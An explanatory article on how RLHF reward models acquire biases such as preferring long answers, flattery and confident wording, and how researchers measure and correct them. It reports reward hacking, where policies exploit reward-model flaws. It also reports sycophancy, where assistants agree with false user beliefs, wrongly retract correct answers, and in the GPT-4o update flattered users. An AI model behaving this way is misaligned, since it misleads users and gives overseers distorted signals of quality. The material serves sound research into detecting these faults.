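# Biases in reward models used for RLHF, and how they are detected and corrected

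## What a reward model is and what counts as a bias in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and developers train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers. The method suits aims that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as being helpful. It has become a common step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

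Some of a reward model's errors are systematic. The model may give higher scores for a feature that usually accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good, such as length, the standard example. A single misjudged answer does little harm, but when the error repeats across prompts, a language model trained on the scores will produce more and more of the feature. Researchers who study reward model bias try to find and remove these repeated errors without creating new ones.

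### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of that model's answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model, now called the "policy", to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

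The preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which answer the annotator chose. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

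People often disagree about which of two responses is better. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Many pairs are presumably close calls, but the labels still depend on who gives them, and the reward model learns only from those labels.

To build the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, remove the last layer (the one that turns internal activations into word probabilities) and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They fit this network with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that converts two scores into a probability of preference:

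P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the update lowers A's score and raises B's.

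Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.0, the prediction at 73% and the loss unchanged. The formula uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a separate constant can be added to all the scores for each prompt without changing how well the model fits the data. The InstructGPT team used this freedom to shift the scores so that their human-written example answers averaged zero. These constants can also mislead anyone measuring bias. If a reward model gives high scores to every answer under prompts that call for long answers, length and score will correlate across the whole pool of answers even if length makes no difference within any prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a prompt-only shift can change a linear estimate of how much the reward model relies on a feature without changing the policy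 that the reward model trains.

A reward model can predict people's choices fairly well on answers like those in its training data. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model's predicted probabilities closely matched the crowdworkers' choices. But they also found significant failures once training pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

### How the score trains a policy

The policy has two goals that pull against each other. It should get a high average reward, and it should stay near the starting model, because the reward model is only accurate on answers of a familiar kind. Developers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the policy's probabilities over answers with the starting model's, and they subtract that distance from the reward after multiplying it by a weight, beta. This KL-regularised objective has an exact optimum:

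policy probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / beta)

The exponential makes small scoring errors matter. Suppose the starting model produces two equally good answers equally often, and the reward model gives one of them an undeserved bonus of 1.0. At beta = 0.5, the bonus multiplies that answer's relative probability by exp(1.0/0.5) = e², or about 7.4, so an even split becomes 88 to 12. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the same bonus corresponds to only a 73 to 27 preference. At beta = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, and the other answer almost never appears.

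The free constant drops out here too, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor and the probabilities must still sum to one. A bonus for a feature that only some answers have does not drop out. Scale also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies. A test that checks only rankings cannot detect this difference.

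Nobody can compute the optimum directly for a language model, because that would mean summing over every possible answer. Developers instead approximate it with reinforcement learning algorithms, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula. It treats beta × log(policy probability / starting probability) as the reward of an answer and fits that quantity to the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is then implicit in the language model's own probabilities, so there is no separate reward model to train.

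A reward model can also steer a policy without training it. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The conventional formula for how far this moves the output from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N. That gives about 1.8 for N = 16, the setting Bai and colleagues used most often when collecting data this way, and about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Much of the research on reward models uses best-of-N as a stand-in for full training because it is easy to set up and analyse.

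### When the score rises and quality falls

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Overoptimization is the stage of training or selection when the score keeps rising but true quality falls.

Measuring that decline with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose "gold" score they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies with PPO and best-of-N. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is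 the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Under PPO, the gold score followed d(a − b·log d). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak.

Ordinary noise does not easily explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues analysed a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or tightly bounded, some of the optimisation only selects for errors that raise the proxy score, but the gold score should still rise whenever the proxy score does. A decline therefore requires noise with a different distribution or another kind of error. One plausible cause is a consistent bonus for a worthless feature.

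The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but in these experiments it worked only as early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the PPO curve to DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score, and the curve fits there too.

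In the newest follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. They proved, in a simplified model where answer quality is normally distributed, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In this model, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. They then repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N up to N = 8,192. The best gold score reached by each proxy tracked the predicted curve closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels). For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm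 fits about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve. They left policy training and human labels for future work.

That slow growth is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix reward models by buying more labels. The result also applies to a reference that is consistent and, by construction, correct, whereas real annotators are inconsistent and make mistakes.

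### What makes a preference a bias

A reward model is biased when it scores answers higher for having a feature that a reference judgement does not favour. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measure this using counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of an answer edited to differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. They take the reward model's score for the version with the feature, subtract its score for the version without, and average the difference across pairs. They also measure how often a judge picks the version with the feature, counting ties as half. The feature is a bias if the average score difference is above zero and the judge picks the version with the feature less than half the time.

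This definition depends on the direction of a preference but not its size. If readers slightly like a feature and the reward model gives it ten times the reward their preference warrants, the definition does not count this as a bias, even though the exponential above means the policy will overuse the feature. Comparing how often the reward model and people each pick the feature would catch some of these cases, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates.

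Choosing a reference to judge bias against is harder. One option is a panel of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human votes on each edited pair and found that reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over five features. Disagreement was lowest for list formatting, at about 15%, because people also preferred the lists. By the panel's standard, most of the reward models' preference for lists was therefore not a bias.

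Where a correct answer exists, it is a stricter reference for judging bias than annotators' preferences, because a reward model can match its annotators well and still be biased against the truth. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. A panel of crowdworkers probably would not have done any better, since Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts.

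The cheapest reference is an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a human reader. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and expected the choice of judge to matter little so long as it was capable and broadly shared human values. That seems fair for oddities such as stray spaces between words, which nobody wants, but much less safe for flattery. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) favoured the sycophantic version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people favoured it about 50% of the time. If judges like those were the reference, a reward model that rewards flattery would appear unbiased. All three models have since been superseded, so the gap may have changed, but the result still depends on the choice of judge.

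A related term is "spurious feature", meaning a feature that is correlated with preferred answers in the data but does not itself make an answer better. More precisely, Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other features are known. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the reader needed. Much of the difficulty in correcting reward models comes from features that, like length, are partly informative.

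### Where bias gets in

Bias enters a reward model most directly through the annotators' own preferences. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A link looks like evidence, and few people click it. A reward model that learns this preference has fit its data correctly, so more labels from the same workers would only make it learn the preference more accurately.

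Biases can also come from accidental regularities in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training collection behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. These counts can't show whether people wanted the lists or whether better-informed answers merely tended to include them, and fitting a reward model to the same labels doesn't separate these explanations either. On edited pairs, which do separate them, the five features studied had a slightly negative average correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with the reward model's (+0.36). Lamparth and colleagues stress that the ambiguity does not shrink as the dataset grows, because many different reward functions explain the same choices equally well.

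Bias can also come from the pretrained network that a reward model starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two different base networks with identical preference data and settings, and the models still ranked value-laden words differently.

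## Preference for long answers, from 2020 onward

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's comparisons to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones written by the original posters, but the summaries had also grown longer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) acknowledges that some of the apparent improvement might only have been extra length, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The team had limited the task to posts whose human-written summaries ran to 24–48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but summaries could still get longer within that range.

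"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used a logistic regression to separate the effect of length from that of quality. The regression predicted which of two summaries people chose, based on which model or person wrote each one and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between equally long summaries. With length controlled, people's preference for the models trained on human feedback over the human-written summaries dropped by about 5 percentage points, though the largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size that had only imitated example summaries.

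The team tested the reward model more directly and found that it had learned to favour longer summaries more strongly than people did. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked how often the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version. Over all the edits, the largest reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

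### A mild skew in the labels and a strong link in the scores

Later RLHF researchers kept seeing outputs get longer and mostly dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it in *A Long Way to Go*, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, upvotes decided which of two answers to a technical question was preferred. In RLCD, which is synthetic, a language model wrote all the replies and was prompted, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the rejected ones. For each dataset, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and then a policy.

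| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Within-prompt correlation of length and score | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The labels show only a mild preference for longer answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar skew, 58%, in test pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The preference is much stronger in the reward models. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score for each prompt, and averaged the results. A value of 1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line with length.

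WebGPT has the mildest skew but the strongest correlation between length and score. A correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, so a small bonus for length can account for most of the variation if the reward model has learned little else. That seems to have happened here, since the WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices correctly.

The researchers' analysis of training supports the same conclusion. They tracked the score gap between the chosen and rejected answer in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward model never learned to distinguish those answers confidently. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, and this accounted for the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes. The reward model may therefore have learned much of its behaviour from a small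 set of easy, length-driven pairs. Removing the skew from the labels didn't always help either. Balancing the RLCD pairs by length only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

The effect also depends on what people were judging. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, and PPO didn't lengthen the answers. This is expected, because a short refusal is usually harmless.

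### How much of the improvement was length

PPO raised the reward on all three datasets. To see how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and measured the gain within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, about half the gain remained within bins, but the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

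The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers shorter. The share of the gain that remained at matched length rose to 15%, so most of the gain was still due to length.

They then threw away the learned reward model and trained a policy on length alone:

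reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of that length gets a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens gets 0.5. The reward depends only on length. Even so, simulated annotators (OpenAI models standing in for people) preferred the policy trained on it to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. They preferred the policies trained on learned reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. By this measure, the learned reward models added almost nothing to the simple length rule.

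The simulated annotators may also like long answers, in which case they would have favoured any policy that wrote more. Singhal and colleagues partly addressed this with a control, in which they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So training on length had improved something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and other easy padding, so the policy had to write more descriptively to increase its reward. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. They used no human judges, so it remains unclear how much people would have valued the change.

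### From a 60% preference to a 58-fold change

The formulas for reward and policy show how a mild skew can grow. Suppose a reward model has learned only that people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one by exp(0.405 / beta). At beta = 0.1, that factor is about 58. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the optimal policy would write the longer one more than 98% of the time.

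In this example, people prefer the shorter answer 40% of the time, but the policy almost never writes it. Small differences in the skew change the factor greatly. At the same beta, WebGPT's 55.7% gives a factor of about 10, while RLCD's 63.1% gives about 214.

Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, and developers usually cap the length of an answer. The calculation also assumes that the longer of two answers gets the same bonus however long both are. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to score against length and found that the score rises steadily among short answers, levels off among longer ones and sometimes falls slightly among the longest. A reward model with a curve like that would give a policy that writes short answers a much stronger incentive to lengthen them than one that already writes long answers.

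### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

A pooled correlation treats the answers to all prompts as one collection. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented case:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.2 |
| A | 200 | 1.0 |
| B | 500 | 3.2 |
| B | 600 | 3.0 |

For both prompts, the shorter answer scores higher, so the correlation between length and score within each prompt is −1. The correlation across all four answers is about 0.94, which looks like a severe length bias, but the policy can only change how it answers the prompt it is given. Training on these scores would therefore shorten its answers. At beta = 0.1, the score gap of 0.2 multiplies the shorter answer's probability relative to the longer one's by about 7.4.

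The pooled correlation comes almost entirely from the higher scores under prompt B. Subtracting 2.0 from both of those scores lowers it to −0.24 but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward model relies on a feature, and to deal with this problem they define a version of the measure that such shifts can't alter.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons. They scored 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model and found that scores tended to rise with length. On the evaluation data, the correlation was 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca, all openly available language models. They describe no grouping by prompt, so these figures are presumably pooled across prompts and can't be compared directly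 with the 0.55–0.72 from Singhal and colleagues.

The pooled correlations were a poor guide to how much training lengthened answers. After PPO, average answer length on the same data rose by about 2% for BLOOMZ, 7% for LLaMA and 34% for Alpaca. Ranking the reward models by pooled correlation gives exactly the opposite order, with Alpaca's the weakest. Three models with different starting points are too few to explain the reversal.

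Differences between prompts can also distort the matched-length comparison by Singhal and colleagues. After training, the bin for answers of 100–120 tokens may hold answers to simple questions that previously got 50-token answers, whereas before training it held answers to questions that called for 100 tokens. If the more demanding questions get higher scores regardless of the answer, the comparison understates how much PPO improved answers apart from their length. The correlations over eight answers to the same prompt don't have this flaw.

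### Whether a preference for length is a mistake

Even a within-prompt correlation can't show that the reward model is wrong to favour length, because a longer answer may also be better. In two examples from the WebGPT policy of Singhal and colleagues, PPO made both answers longer but clearly improved only the first. That prompt was a multiple-choice question about what a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the policy answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and went through the other options. The second prompt asked why adults don't roll off the bed. Before PPO, the policy gave a single sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it gave a long paragraph that digresses into medication for restless sleepers and concludes that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

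Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that much of the apparent preference for long answers is a preference for information. They split the quality of an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other qualities that don't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

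In one test, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, and it didn't judge them by length alone. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When GPT-4 was asked for a detailed answer covering all the relevant aspects, that answer beat its ordinary one, which in turn beat a concise one.

That is good evidence against the simplest account of length bias, in which any extra text helps. It is weaker evidence that the preference is harmless, because the judge was a language model and entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not whether the reader wanted it. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-4 voted for the longer of two answers about how to decide whether a tweet was offensive, while people voted for the concise one.

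Human ratings show that extra length can be valuable when answers start out too short. Stiennon and colleagues also had people rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The largest model trained on human feedback had learned from short Reddit summaries, and its news summaries averaged only 175 characters. Among these, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher. Among the human-written reference summaries, which averaged 314 characters, the same increase was associated with a rating only 0.14 points higher.

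The value of length also depends on the question, since a tutorial needs more words than a date. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier attempts to remove length bias made reward models less accurate because they ignored the legitimate influence of length. Their method adds a component that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward to suit it, so that a long answer can keep its advantage where people want one.

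These are good reasons not to treat every correlation with length as an error, but some of the correlation is spurious. In the editing test by Stiennon and colleagues, the shorter summary was meant to be an improvement and most people agreed that it was better, but the reward model preferred it much less often than they did. The confident mistakes that Singhal and colleagues found are also hard to justify as a preference for information, since the preference labels favoured the shorter answer in those pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, describe the fault as "conflating verbosity with quality", which fits this evidence better than a claim that length is worthless.

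The bias has persisted beyond the early reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on pairs with a known better answer, rewritten in plainer and richer styles. It picked the better answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was also the longer or more heavily formatted one, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the worse answer had the richer style. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. The test mixes length with formatting, so the effect can't be attributed to length alone. Some newer reward models show the opposite bias, penalising verbosity in controlled edits.

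### Why DPO lengthens answers too

DPO lengthens answers even though it has no separate reward model that could learn a length bias. On the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, DPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO lengthened answers more on all three datasets. DPO's implicit reward predicted the preference labels less accurately than the separate reward models did, so better learning of people's preferences doesn't explain its smaller increases.

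The main cause is that DPO learns from the same skewed labels. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else distinguishes the two, the best-fitting gap between their implicit rewards (beta times a log-probability ratio) is 0.405. At beta = 0.1, that gap produces the same 58-fold shift towards the longer answer as before.

DPO also makes length easy to learn. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. Suppose training makes every token about 1% more likely, which adds 0.01 per token to the sum. An answer of 100 tokens gains 1.0 and one of 300 tokens gains 3.0. At beta = 0.1, their implicit rewards rise by 0.1 and 0.3. When the chosen answer is longer, a slight increase in each token's probability is therefore enough to open a large gap between the rewards.

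The same thing happens in reverse when the rejected answer is longer, because small cuts to the probabilities of many tokens also add up. The two effects might roughly cancel if the longer answer won half the time, but in data where it wins 60% of the time, the upward pushes outnumber the downward ones. Zhao and colleagues mention later variants of DPO that normalise this sum per token or add a separate term to restrain length.

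The growth in length also inflates the measured benefit of DPO. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2 models (an openly available family) with and without DPO, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and a modified version in which the reference is about as long as the answer being tested. DPO raised the win rate on both, but by more on the original, where the references stayed the same length as the models' answers got longer.

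## Preference for agreement and confident wording, from 2022 onward

Researchers can detect a reward model's preference for long answers by counting words. A preference for flattery or false confidence is harder to detect, because the people who would normally judge the answers may share it.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that models trained with RLHF tend to agree with users. In its multiple-choice tests, users introduced themselves and stated their views on subjects such as politics or philosophy, and the models tended to choose answers that matched those views. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Perez and colleagues suspected that human preference judgements caused it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language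 Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested that explanation and examined whether released products were also sycophantic.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in all five assistants it tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though each assistant could name the right one when asked directly.

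### What people's choices reward

To find out whether the labels encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 named features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ weight × feature))

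Each feature was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The prior for each weight was concentrated near zero, with positive and negative values equally likely, so a feature got a large weight only if the data supported it.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though its rank varied with the set-up. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

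A difference of six points can have a large effect. It is about the size of the skew towards longer answers in WebGPT, which becomes a roughly tenfold shift under the optimal policy at beta = 0.1.

One weakness of the regression is that GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful. If GPT-4 and the annotators shared a misconception, the analysis would record a preference for the false answer as a preference for truth. The weights are also correlations, so the weight on agreement may partly reflect some quality missing from the list of 23.

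### Persuasive agreement against plain correction

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test with known right answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they compared a sycophantic answer with two truthful ones, a bare correction and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. They used best-of-N sampling with an earlier reward model (N = 4,096) to make the sycophantic answers as persuasive as they could.

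The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that gap could reflect a preference for explanation, since the sycophantic answer gave reasons and the bare correction gave no details. In the fairer comparison, with the explained correction, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

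Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers without internet access. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so wounded pride can't explain their choices, and presumably they couldn't tell which answer was right.

This reward model's effect on a policy depended on how it was used. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select the best of up to 32 ordinary answers, the selected answers repeated users' wrong poem attributions less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, both this repetition and biased feedback increased. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so they aren't a clean comparison of the two methods. They do show that examining the reward model alone isn't enough to determine how sycophantic a trained policy will be.

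The same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The model had therefore learned something about truthfulness in training that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

### A line that reads "Confidence: 9"

Stated confidence is easier to isolate than agreement, because a researcher can add it to an answer without changing the answer itself. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and appended a confidence score out of 10 to each answer, either high (a random number from 7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, even when RewardBench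 had marked that answer as the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer in a pair had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the models ranked the worse answer first much more often.

Annotators can't have taught the models this directly because, as Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets rarely contain answers with numerical confidence scores. The models must have learned a preference from other wording, or from pretraining, and extended it to these scores.

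Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One fine-tunes the reward model on copies of preference pairs with confidence scores added, and trains it to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score with its confidence statement removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 if it claims 90% confidence and 1.1 if it claims 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 if it claims 90% confidence and 0.9 if it claims 10%, so expressing doubt now raises the score of a poor answer.

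Both corrections reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had an error of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. Neither method checks responses against correct answers. A response counts as poor if the reward model gives it a low score or an annotator rejected it, so a fluent but false answer that scores well would still get extra reward for sounding sure.

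The detailed results also complicate the claim that PPO makes models overconfident. In nine of the twelve comparisons with the Llama model, ordinary PPO lowered calibration error relative to the starting model, partly because accuracy often rose. The result reversed when the researchers kept the ordinary reward model but asked for confidence scores in some of the training prompts. Calibration error then rose above the starting model's in nine of twelve comparisons. This makes sense if the bias in the reward model does its damage mainly when the policy's training answers contain the feature it favours. (The differences for the other model they tested, Mistral 7B, were small and mixed.)

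### The penalty on "I'm not sure"

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored differently worded replies to questions about the capitals of countries. Plain statements got an average score of 4.03, replies with expressions of certainty got 0.82, and hedged replies got −1.86. The model therefore penalised expressions of doubt heavily, but it did not reward emphatic wording in general.

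Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source in four datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but do not particularly favor certainty. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of these labels reflect human preferences.

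The reward model was much more biased against hedged replies than the annotators, whose bias was mild. If its scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to choosing the plain one 99.7% of the time. The comparison with the annotators is rough, because a hedge makes up more of a one-line answer about a capital city than of a long dialogue. Still, the length results show a similar pattern, with a small skew in the labels and a strong preference in the scores.

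In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty. A preference for plain statements may therefore be harmful, because a model that drops its hedges sounds certain to readers even when it doesn't claim to be.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five reward models, including recent leading ones, still penalise hedging. Overconfidence can also be a side effect of correcting another bias, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalised length.

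### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

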